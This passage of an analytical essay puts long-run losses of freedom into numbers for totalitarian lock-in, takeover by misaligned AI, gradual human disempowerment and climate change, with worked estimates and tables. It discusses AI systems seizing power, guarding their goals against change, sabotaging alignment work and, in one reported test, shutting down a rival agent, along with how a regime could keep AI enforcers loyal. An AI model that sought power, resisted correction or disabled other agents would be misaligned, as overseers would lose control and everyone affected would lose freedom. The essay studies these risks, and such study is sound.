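Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. If the number of independent countries never falls during that time, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. If we ignore the cases in between, these figures imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his 5% estimate would fall to 3% if parents controlled the screening and rise to 10% if governments regulated it extensively. He offers the numbers as informed guesses, and no dataset could confirm them.

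The careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5%, but its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes his figure as the chance of *perpetual* totalitarianism. Caplan's figure includes a regime that falls after 1,001 years. Someone could accept his estimate and still think a million-year regime very unlikely, so part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

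### How AGI could remove each source of change

Caplan's essay concerns states run by people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go through the usual reasons why governments change and argue that AGI could deal with each of them if it ran the state.

The first reason is that later generations reinterpret or forget what the founders wanted. Writing preserves some of the founders' aims, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. With AGI, a regime could store an entire mind that understood those aims and consult it about any new case. Computers can also correct copying errors. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

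Rulers also depend on people who may turn against them. A coup needs soldiers to join it or stand aside, and a general strike can stop the economy. If loyal AI systems did the work of the army, police and civil service, the regime would no longer need anyone's cooperation. Those systems wouldn't age, and their designers could leave out the desire for status or survival that tempts human officials.

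This requires AI that reliably pursues the regime's goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. The three researchers think a regime would face an easier version of the problem than a company in a competitive market, because human-level ability would be enough, the systems could be slow and expensive, and the regime could ban better-performing rivals.

The harder question is whether loyal systems would stay loyal as they learned. New experience might gradually change an AI's values, and error correction can't prevent this, because nothing has gone wrong with the copying. The researchers suggest several precautions:

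- The regime could regularly reset its systems to a version it had already tested.
- Before an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and compare their answers.
- Less experienced systems could supervise more experienced ones and stop any dangerous action.
- If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the regime could forbid all discussion of it, and in the extreme case stop philosophy and technology altogether.

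Outsiders can also bring change, by invading or by setting an example. A regime that already controlled most of the world's economy and weapons could prevent any rival from arising. It could have an AI watch every person, though the researchers doubt it would need to. In 2022, computing hardware that might match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people continuously would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the surveillance would cost about 7% of that output. Computing prices have fallen between sixfold and three-hundredfold per decade.

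Natural disasters would be a minor threat. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption endangers people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared.

MacAskill adds that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who did die could design successors who shared their values. People might also edit their own minds. For example, a zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, or party members could prove their loyalty by making it unbreakable.

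His last mechanism is defence dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. If that became permanent, a totalitarian state could survive without ruling the world. But defence dominance would also protect free countries from conquest, so the likely result is a lasting tyranny over only some of humanity. A regime with a *d* of 0.8 that ruled a fifth of the world's population would have a *d* of 0.16 for the world as a whole.

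### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly argue that lock-in is feasible. They think an AI-run institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They call the arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats solid, and are somewhat less sure that AI can be made loyal and kept that way. They are most confident about stability on Earth, because a regime willing to stagnate would meet few surprises. We can't infer from this whether anyone will build such an institution, or whether it would be totalitarian. The same methods could protect a democracy or a ban on certain weapons.

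MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilisation does, partly because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves and their beliefs. For example, the Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209, killed about 200,000 members of a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Rulers who could live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to entrench their rule and beliefs, since they would enjoy the results. But his claim covers every kind of lasting effect, including the liberal values of the American constitution coming to govern the world, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of totalitarian lock-in.

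Much depends on whether one group could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Caplan doubted in 2008 that any country could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to do so. MacAskill thinks AI could speed up progress so much that even a small lead would become decisive. If he is right, a world dictatorship could arise without the centuries of gradual political union that Caplan had in mind.

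### Evidence from AI surveillance

Governments already use AI against unrest. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, combines records of protests in China with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also developed more new products afterwards, so political control and commercial progress supported each other.

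More recent evidence shows officials looking for other uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes the company banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a tool that would use travel and police records to track Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. The proposal is evidence that someone wanted such a tool, but much weaker evidence that it would work.

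If Caplan is right about why regimes fall, even very effective surveillance of the public would lower the exit rate only a little. Protest is one cause among several, and none of these findings concerns disloyalty at the top. 80,000 Hours point out that better lie detection could help a regime remove officials who weren't true believers. That capability, or an army that needed no soldiers, would be more worrying than more cameras. Technology also helps a regime's opponents. Caplan cites critics of George Orwell who note that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise. Encrypted messages help people do this today.

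### Would it really last?

The economist Robin Hanson expects competition to keep changing civilisations. In his account of space settlement, colonies differ from one another and the fastest-spreading ones take over the frontier, whatever their founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues answer that colonies with error-corrected values could remain faithful across any distance, and that a dominant regime could prevent unauthorised departures. This is convincing if the regime dominates before anyone leaves. If several powers set out at once, a regime that gave up growth for stability would have the same problem as Caplan's hermit states.

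Hanson has also argued that complex software gets harder to adapt as it ages, until replacing it is easier than repairing it. A regime could reload the original version, but that version would become more and more out of date as the world changed. Stopping all change would solve this problem, but it would also leave the regime less able to handle anything new.

The rulers might also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a dictator could later give up power, though he thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because dictators don't have to listen to opponents or justify themselves to anyone. If an immortal dictator has a 1 in 500 chance each year of restoring freedom, the expected duration is at most 500 years, however reliable his machines are. A much longer lock-in requires rulers who bind themselves as well as their subjects. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody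 may want to build an institution that even they could never change.

They seem least sure how to answer the objection that the system could fail technically. They worry that one cyberattack could do worldwide damage when so much depends on one system. Majority voting protects against independent errors, but a thousand identical copies of an AI may all share the same flaw. A failure wouldn't necessarily free anyone, though, because the enforcers could stop obeying the dictator and keep control themselves, leaving people under another unaccountable ruler.

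### A range for *d* and *h*

If a totalitarian regime already rules the whole world, its expected duration depends mostly on how much it still needs people. If people run everything, the regime might fall about once a century, and perhaps half of those falls would restore freedom, so *h* is about 1 in 200. If AI does most of the enforcement but human rulers can still quarrel, die or relent, 1 in 1,000 seems plausible. If AI enforces everything and the rulers can't or won't change course, *h* might be 1 in 100,000. The chances in the table are rough judgements, and the background end rate is again 1 in 100,000.

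| Who keeps the regime in power | *h* | Chance | Expected duration | Expected years within the first 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 in 200 | 60% | 200 years | 200 |
| AI under human rulers | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 990 years | 990 |
| AI enforcing fixed aims | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 50,000 years | 9,060 |
| Weighted average | | | about 5,400 years | about 1,320 |

With a *d* of 0.8, the expected loss is about 4,300 freedom-years over all time, or 1,060 over ten thousand years. Raising *d* from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the all-time loss only from about 3,250 to 4,900. Lowering the chance of fully automated enforcement from 10% to 1%, and adding the other 9 percentage points to the first row, cuts the all-time loss to about 750. The most useful evidence would therefore show whether a regime can do without human cooperation altogether, and whether its rulers would give up the power to change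 their minds.

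## Scoring misaligned AI

An AI system that seized power for itself would need no human soldiers or officials and have no human master who might die or relent, so it would lack most of the weaknesses that have brought down dictatorships. It is less clear how much freedom people would lose. An AI whose goals conflict with ours might kill everyone, confine the survivors to a few small settlements, or look after us well but never let us decide anything important. People could also lose their influence over the world without any AI seizing power.

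### Four end states

On the total view, extinction has a freedom loss (*d*) of 1, but it would be hard to bring about. People live in very different places, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. One explanation is that an AI, unlike a volcano, could search for survivors. It might also cover the planet with factories and power plants, even if that left nowhere for people to live.

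An AI might instead let people live because it had some use for them, or because its training left it with a weak concern for human life. If it took most of the land and energy for its own projects, the survivors would have few options and no way to protect what they had left.

In a more comfortable version, the AI gives people good health, plenty of money and the freedom to travel, marry and worship, but nobody can overrule it or switch it off. Sparrow's comparison with well-treated pets fits this case.

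In the last end state, AI systems do most of the work in firms, governments and the media, and these institutions gradually stop responding to what people want. This happens without a takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose much of their share of wealth and influence but may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle even to meet their basic needs. If the process ends with an AI firmly in charge, the years after that count as AI rule.

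The illustrative scores below use the same sheet as the scores for dictatorships. The last two columns again give *d* with equal weights and with 80% of the weight on personal options.

| | Options | Protection | Self-government | *d*, equal weights | *d*, mostly options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (total view) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI rule with few options | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
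| AI rule in comfort | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Gradual loss, people comfortable | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Gradual loss, people poor | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The choice of weights matters most for comfortable AI rule, because people keep most of their personal options but lose all their self-government. AI rule is worse than an ordinary autocracy under equal weights, where the autocracy scored 0.60, but better when most of the weight is on personal options, where the autocracy scored 0.39.

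Comfortable AI rule could score as a gain. If the AI gave people one and a half times the personal options of the baseline future, their options loss would be −0.5, making *d* 0.5 with equal weights and −0.2 with most of the weight on options. But the baseline future probably also includes advanced AI, working for people who can still change their minds about how to use it. The ruling AI would have to give people much more than they could get from AI under their own control, and it isn't obvious why it would.

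### How long AI rule might last

Power and resources help with almost any goal, so many researchers expect capable AI systems to seek them, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) explains. Similar reasoning suggests that an AI would protect its goals, because a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Forethought's essay on path-dependence gives a human example, in which somebody chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that preference. An AI that could edit itself might lock in its goals in the same way.

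The backups and regular resets that could keep a dictator's machines loyal would work for AI rulers as well, and software doesn't age. People would also become less able to take over again, because hardly anyone would know how to run the power grid or the courts after machines had done it for a few generations.

On the other hand, an AI that improves itself has to make sure that its successors share its goals, which is the problem its makers failed to solve. Copies that learn from different experiences might develop different goals and compete with one another, though this would do little to help the people they rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how systems that don't prioritise power tend to lose influence to systems that do, which could be catastrophic even if the systems start out aligned.

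If one AI regime replaced another every century, but only one in fifty of the new regimes set people free, the exit rate (*h*) would be 1 in 5,000 a year. Replacing an AI regime may be less likely to free people than replacing a human dictator, because some of the dictator's human rivals may want what his subjects want, while an AI's rivals may have no interest in people.

An AI might also stop valuing the arrangement, for example if it had kept people in comfort because they were useful and they no longer were. It could then free them or stop feeding them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says people would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future, even if those systems had gained control gradually.

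The possibility that AI rule ends in extinction matters more than the rule itself. Suppose comfortable AI rule has a *d* of 0.7, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ending in restored freedom, and the same chance of ending in extinction. With the usual background end rate of 1 in 100,000, the rule lasts about 4,800 years on average, and about 3,300 freedom-years are lost. But it has a 48% chance of ending in extinction, which on the total view adds an expected loss of about 47,600 freedom-years.

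### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if AI improved only step by step and no system ever plotted against them.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people's interests to a fair extent, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy.
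3. People also have influence because these systems can't run without them. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
4. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, firms and states that still rely on people fall behind those that don't.
5. Once firms and states can do without people, they have less reason to serve them, and the deliberate controls weaken too.
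6. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, because money influences politics, and politics and culture influence where the money goes. Eventually the process may be impossible to reverse.

The state is probably the clearest case. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, that reason would disappear, much as governments funded by oil can often neglect their citizens. If machines also did the policing, the government would no longer need people's consent. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean, so the elections would decide less and less.

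Culture would lose a safeguard against harmful beliefs. In the past, beliefs that made people unproductive or got them killed also weakened the society that held them. A society that machines kept running could hold such beliefs indefinitely.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a possible early stage. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if the assistants steer them towards work that doesn't reflect human values. The drift away from human values could therefore begin while people still hold the jobs.

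*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a mechanism inside government. AI systems that select news to attract attention push officials towards visible crises, which use up the staff and money that long-term planning needs. Once people's ability to govern falls below some threshold, rebuilding it takes more resources than any institution will commit. In Sahoo's simulations, this loss takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. The simulations show how safeguards might only delay the loss, but these timescales can't support a forecast because they depend on the model's assumptions rather than on data about real governments.

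### Would everyone lose influence?

The end of wages would not by itself make humanity poor. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own the companies and the computers. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds similarly to the worry that AI-run corporations would accumulate the world's wealth, arguing that governments could redistribute it and people would still have the vote. Both answers assume that governments go on acting for their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The first answer also allows ownership to become extremely unequal.

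It is harder to explain how the people at the top would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI systems were honest, they would hear about the danger in time, and a group that small could probably agree on limits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, a future in which everybody loses influence is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This seems a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it is much less reassuring for the other eight billion people, who could still lose their influence to those few.

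The same critique includes a more plausible version of the argument, in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Hundreds of firms compete to sell them, and the ones that flatter their users sell best. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on projects of their own, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. Those who object use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy. However, AI might not stay slightly misaligned for years if millions of AI systems were working on fixing the problem. They might solve it, or they might sabotage the work, which would make this an ordinary case of AI seeking power.

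Another objection is that handing over decisions may be good for us. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that did what we wanted might give us more control over what happens. The score should depend on whether people could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count delegation as permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

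Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios contain almost no opposition. Every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without strikes, bans or new political movements. That would be odd, since people have often resisted new technologies. It therefore seems reasonable to assign gradual loss a higher exit rate than a takeover. But Jedlička also thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, so opposition might bring dangers of its own.

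Some critics question how much influence people have to lose. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* notes that even in a democracy, a majority of voters can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people well enough today for the gradual disempowerment argument to apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Because *d* is a share of the baseline, losing all self-government scores 1 even if the baseline contained very little of it. Anyone who expects the baseline future to be mostly undemocratic should therefore give self-government less weight.

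### A range for AI rule and gradual loss

For AI rule, it seems reasonable to give equal probability to an exit rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, if AI regimes turn out to be unstable, and 1 in 100,000 a year if not. For gradual loss, the table uses a 70% chance that people reverse it at a rate of 1 in 100 a year, a 20% chance of 1 in 1,000 and a 10% chance of 1 in 100,000. All these probabilities are rough guesses. The values of *d* use equal weights.

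| | *d* | Expected duration | Freedom-years lost, all time | Freedom-years lost, first 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (total view) | 1 | 100,000 years | 100,000 | 9,500 |
| AI rule with few options | 0.97 | 25,500 years | 24,700 | 4,900 |
| AI rule in comfort | 0.70 | 25,500 years | 17,800 | 3,500 |
| Gradual loss, people comfortable | 0.40 | 5,300 years | 2,100 | 470 |
| Gradual loss, people poor | 0.80 | 5,300 years | 4,200 | 940 |

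These figures leave out the chance that AI rule or gradual loss later ends in extinction, which could easily be the largest part of the harm. On a wide person-affecting view, the loss from extinction is only about forty freedom-years, and every other scenario in the table is worse.

### Takeover by people or by AI

A small group of people might also use AI to take over the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how the head of a leading AI project could end up with millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Having a human in charge would not necessarily make this better than a takeover by AI.

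In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards the opposite view. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than any society monitors its members. He finds current systems more patient, honest and unselfish than most people.

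However, the comparison has to be between the people and the AI systems that would seize power, and both are likely to have worse values than average. Davidson is much less sure what future AI systems will value than what people value, so an AI that takes over could be much worse than the average AI. Suppose people's values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, AI systems' values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and only those scoring below −1 seize power. The people who seize power then average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8, even though AI systems as a whole score higher on average.

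Davidson thinks this reasoning overstates the problem. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and accepts correction, and only partly on how it wants the world to be. Its training might have failed to instil that respect for laws and acceptance of correction, but largely succeeded in shaping those wishes. A person who takes over the world is likely to be self-obsessed and manipulative. People also torture others out of sadism or revenge, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do. He admits that a completely secure dictator would have fewer reasons to hurt anyone, and that future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness.

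Many LessWrong replies to Davidson's essay concern extinction. One commenter argued that AI systems often learn goals their trainers never intended, and that many such goals would lead to human extinction, while almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this, and that if Hitler hadn't needed other people's cooperation, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and replaced them with machines. The first commenter replied that most of what people want involves other people, even if only to see them cower, and that a bad regime can still change as long as some people survive. The commenters still disagreed about whether artificial company would satisfy a dictator.

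Davidson asks whose values would produce the better future, whereas this comparison is about who would leave people freer. His point about sadism is important, but it mostly concerns suffering, which needs a separate measure. For freedom, the chance of extinction and the expected duration probably matter more than the ruler's character. On the earlier estimates, a totalitarian world regime run by people loses about 4,300 freedom-years and comfortable AI rule loses 17,800, although the AI takes less freedom each year. If a human dictator gave AI systems fixed aims and his regime had an exit rate of 1 in 100,000, it would last as long as the most durable AI rule. At that exit rate, his regime would lose 40,000 freedom-years and comfortable AI rule would lose 35,000. A human takeover is therefore better mainly if people keep the power to end it and the AI would probably have killed everyone.

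A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* took this reasoning further. They argued that if a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, anyone who puts the risk of AI takeover above 10% should prefer a human takeover that prevented it. The weak point is the assumption that a coup would prevent an AI takeover. Its leaders would have to give AI systems control of the weapons and the police, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over afterwards. Anyone planning a coup could also use this argument to justify it.

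### Whether the freedom of AI systems counts

These scores count only human freedom. If AI systems can have interests of their own, some of Schmidt's reasons for valuing freedom may apply to them too. A system that could revise its goals and learn from experiments would have a use for options. A system whose goals never changed would have much less use for them, like the people whom a dictator designs to be content. The Forethought essay predicts that AI systems will make up the vast majority of the beings we create after AGI, and their makers will choose their preferences.

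Including AI systems can turn extinction from a net loss of freedom into a net gain. Suppose there is a 25% chance that their freedom counts, and that an AI civilisation would have as many members as humanity, each with half our baseline freedom. On average, this offsets 12.5% of what people lost, so the net loss from extinction falls from 100,000 freedom-years to 87,500. If the AI systems outnumbered people by a hundred to one, their expected freedom would be 12.5 times what people lost. It would also be unclear how many of them to count, since a thousand identical copies might be a thousand individuals or one.

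Counting the freedom of AI systems also changes the baseline. A future in which people keep billions of them under strict control is then very unfree, so replacing it loses less freedom. The better course is to score human freedom first, then repeat the calculation with AI systems included in both the baseline and the bad outcome, because including them only in the outcome makes a takeover look better than it is.

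### Evidence and forecasts

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site. In one test, where several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent. Anthropic had designed the tests to bring out bad behaviour, so they show what the model can do under pressure, not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

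METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report in October. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. The rating covers only the models Anthropic assessed, so it may not hold for more capable ones.

AI models are improving quickly. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The newest models could already do most of the tasks in its test suite, so METR was working on tests for stronger models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between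 March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

Mowshowitz writes that, by a naive extrapolation, AI may be less than a year away from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could still appear, or the companies could choose to stop. If the extrapolation is right, people may have very little time to respond to gradual disempowerment before AI is capable enough to take over.

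None of this evidence directly measures the probability of a catastrophe, and estimates vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that leading experts consider the risk of AI takeover substantial. Mowshowitz thinks AI progress at the current pace would probably kill everyone. The researcher Rose Hadshar concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* estimated a probability of about 40% for gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about 10% for a direct takeover by AI.

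A single probability of takeover is hard to use in a ranking because it combines extinction with survival under AI rule. With the estimates above, a 10% chance of takeover means an expected loss of 10,000 freedom-years if the AI would kill everyone, but about 1,800 if it would keep people in comfort.

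## Scoring climate catastrophe and civilisational collapse

Some of the carbon dioxide we emit this year will still be in the air in a hundred thousand years. But people could regain the freedom they lose to warming much sooner by irrigating fields, moving, getting richer or taking the carbon back out of the air, so the exit rate (*h*) for climate damage depends more on what people do than on geology. Collapse, by contrast, could last much longer than its physical cause. The smoke from a nuclear war would probably clear within about a decade, but rebuilding might take thousands of years.

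### How long the carbon and the warming last

The ocean absorbs most of the carbon dioxide we emit, but this makes the water more acidic and less able to absorb more. *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide* (Archer, Eby and colleagues, 2009) compared nine models and found that 20–35% stays in the air after the ocean and atmosphere reach a balance, which takes 200 to 2,000 years. Reactions with calcium carbonate, mostly on the sea floor, then remove more over 3,000 to 7,000 years, and the slow weathering of rock removes the rest. In models that include all three processes, about 17–33% of the carbon dioxide is still in the air after 1,000 years and 10–15% after 10,000.

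Newer simulations give similar results. *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2* (Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the carbon dioxide is gone within 197 to 1,820 years of the peak, with larger emissions taking longer. About 4.3% remains beyond 100,000 years. In their model, warming falls slowly after the first millennium and has fallen by more than half after 10,000 years. If people burned slightly more than all conventional fossil fuel reserves, the world would warm by 6.4°C at the peak and still be about 1.4°C warmer after 100,000 years.

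Any single "lifetime" for carbon dioxide is therefore misleading. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a range of 50 to 200 years, which is roughly how long the ocean takes to absorb its share. Archer and colleagues calculate an average of 12,000 to 14,000 years, or about 45,000 if rock weathers more slowly. The last tenth of the carbon accounts for about 10,000 years of the lower average, much as the unlikely durable regime dominated the average in the earlier example. None of these figures measures how long people would be less free.

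Sea level responds even more slowly than temperature because ice sheets melt slowly. The IPCC's 2021 assessment projects that seas will rise by 2 to 6 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 2°C, and by 4 to 10 metres if it stops at 3°C. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, writes that about 2°C of warming would probably cause an irreversible loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regain its present shape even if temperatures returned to today's level.

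The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report* (October 2026) projects 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies, with further warming afterwards. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the report projects 2.6°C if countries keep their latest pledges and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. In its best case, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The outlook is worse than it was a year earlier, partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers have raised their estimates of past emissions, as a co-author explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

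### How long people would be less free

Suppose that warming removes 10% of people's freedom at its peak. If the loss stayed at that level for a thousand years and then shrank steadily to half by year 10,000, people would lose about 775 freedom-years over the 10,000 years. If adaptation and carbon removal gave the loss an exit rate of 1 in 200 a year, they would lose about 20. Emissions are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how people respond.

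Carbon removal could shorten the physical change itself. Even in the best case, returning to 1.5°C requires removing and storing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, equal to eight years of current emissions. According to the UN report, it is doubtful that this is achievable. Eos, a science magazine, reports that returning to 1.5°C this century becomes increasingly difficult if warming exceeds 1.8°C. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote another UN report on the subject, told Carrier Management (2026) that whether the overshoot lasts for decades or millennia depends on how ambitious governments are.

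A ranking that covers ten thousand years can allow much more time for removing carbon dioxide. The UN report's rule of thumb is that 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide add about 0.1°C of warming. If removing that amount cools the world equally, going from 2.8°C of warming to 1.5°C means removing about 2,600 billion tonnes. At 10 billion tonnes a year, this would take 260 years. At an assumed price of $200 a tonne, it would cost $2 trillion a year, or nearly 2% of today's world output. This would be a heavy burden for a poor world, but not for one several times richer than ours. Civilisation would have to keep paying for centuries, which is one reason political stability matters so much for the climate score.

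Wealth and migration could restore freedom even in a world that stayed hot. Kemp cites research suggesting that for thousands of years most people have lived in places with annual temperatures averaging around 13°C. But Singapore averages about 28°C, and with money and air conditioning its people have far more options than most people in cooler countries. Money helps less if someone has to work outdoors. Migration helps only if people can afford to leave and other countries let them in, so people could lose much more freedom from the same warming if borders were closed.

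Some losses from climate change are permanent. In Health Policy Watch, Roberts says that returning to 1.5°C would not return us to the world we left. An island lost to the sea would stay under water, but its former inhabitants' great-grandchildren might be as free as anyone else if they grew up as full citizens of another country. They would have lost the valuable option of living there, and perhaps a culture and a state of their own, but they would still be free in most other ways. Treating every irreversible physical change as a permanent loss of overall freedom would greatly exaggerate how long people's freedom is reduced.

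### The options that climate change removes

Land that is low or already very hot becomes uninhabitable first. Health Policy Watch reports that a sea-level rise of only 5 to 10 centimetres by 2050 could double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical Pacific. Salt water also ruins wells and fields, so people may lose their livelihoods before their homes. On the Ability View, these losses reduce freedom even if nobody orders anyone to leave.

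Other losses are less visible. A government that has to spend 3% of national income on sea walls, moving towns and repairing storm damage can't spend that money on schools or leave it with taxpayers. If warming stopped, this cost might fall, but some of it would continue for centuries because of rising seas.

The last kind of loss comes from the response to warming. The longer a country waits to cut emissions, the more abruptly it may have to restrict driving, heating, building and farming later. Germany's highest court based a ruling on this possibility.

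### The German climate order of 2021

Germany's 2019 Climate Change Act required greenhouse gas emissions to fall by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It set annual limits up to that year but left later reductions almost entirely unspecified. Young people in Germany, including the activist Luisa Neubauer, brought constitutional complaints, as did people in Bangladesh and Nepal.

In its order of 24 March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court started from a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below some limit. An expert council that advises the German government had calculated that, from 2020 onwards, Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C, with the world's budget shared out by population. The emissions that the Act allowed up to 2030 would have used most of this budget. Even if a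 billion tonnes had been left, they would have lasted less than two years at Germany's 2020 emissions rate. The court accepted that the budget was uncertain, but held that the legislature still had to take it into account.

The court reasoned that almost everything people do still causes emissions, directly or indirectly. If one generation made only modest cuts and used most of the emissions budget, the next would have to cut so drastically that nearly every constitutional freedom would be at risk. Because the constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, even very painful restrictions might later be lawful. The court held that the Act was already affecting future freedom, because it allowed people to use up the budget on which that freedom would depend. The only remedy was to spread the burden more fairly in advance. The court called this protection of freedom over time an "intertemporal"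 guarantee, and Schmidt cites it as a legal precedent for his concern with future freedom.

The ruling was narrower than news reports often suggested. The court objected to the missing rules for the years after 2030 and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to supply them. It didn't find that the state had failed in its duty to protect people from climate change, and it didn't strike down the 2030 target. Within months, parliament raised that target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

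Courts elsewhere have since used similar reasoning, mostly to require climate plans. In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049 and so pushed too much of the burden into the future. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland, partly because the country had not set a carbon budget or an equivalent limit. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave this reasoning some support by treating fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' climate duties. But the reasoning has limits even in Germany, where the Constitutional Court declined in January 2022 to hear complaints against individual states because no state had its own binding carbon budget.

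In a long-run ranking, the loss the German court had in mind is real but fairly small. Harsh limits on emissions would restrict people only until they had cleaner ways to travel, heat their homes and make things. If such limits removed 10% of freedom for thirty years, people would lose 3 freedom-years.

### The extreme case

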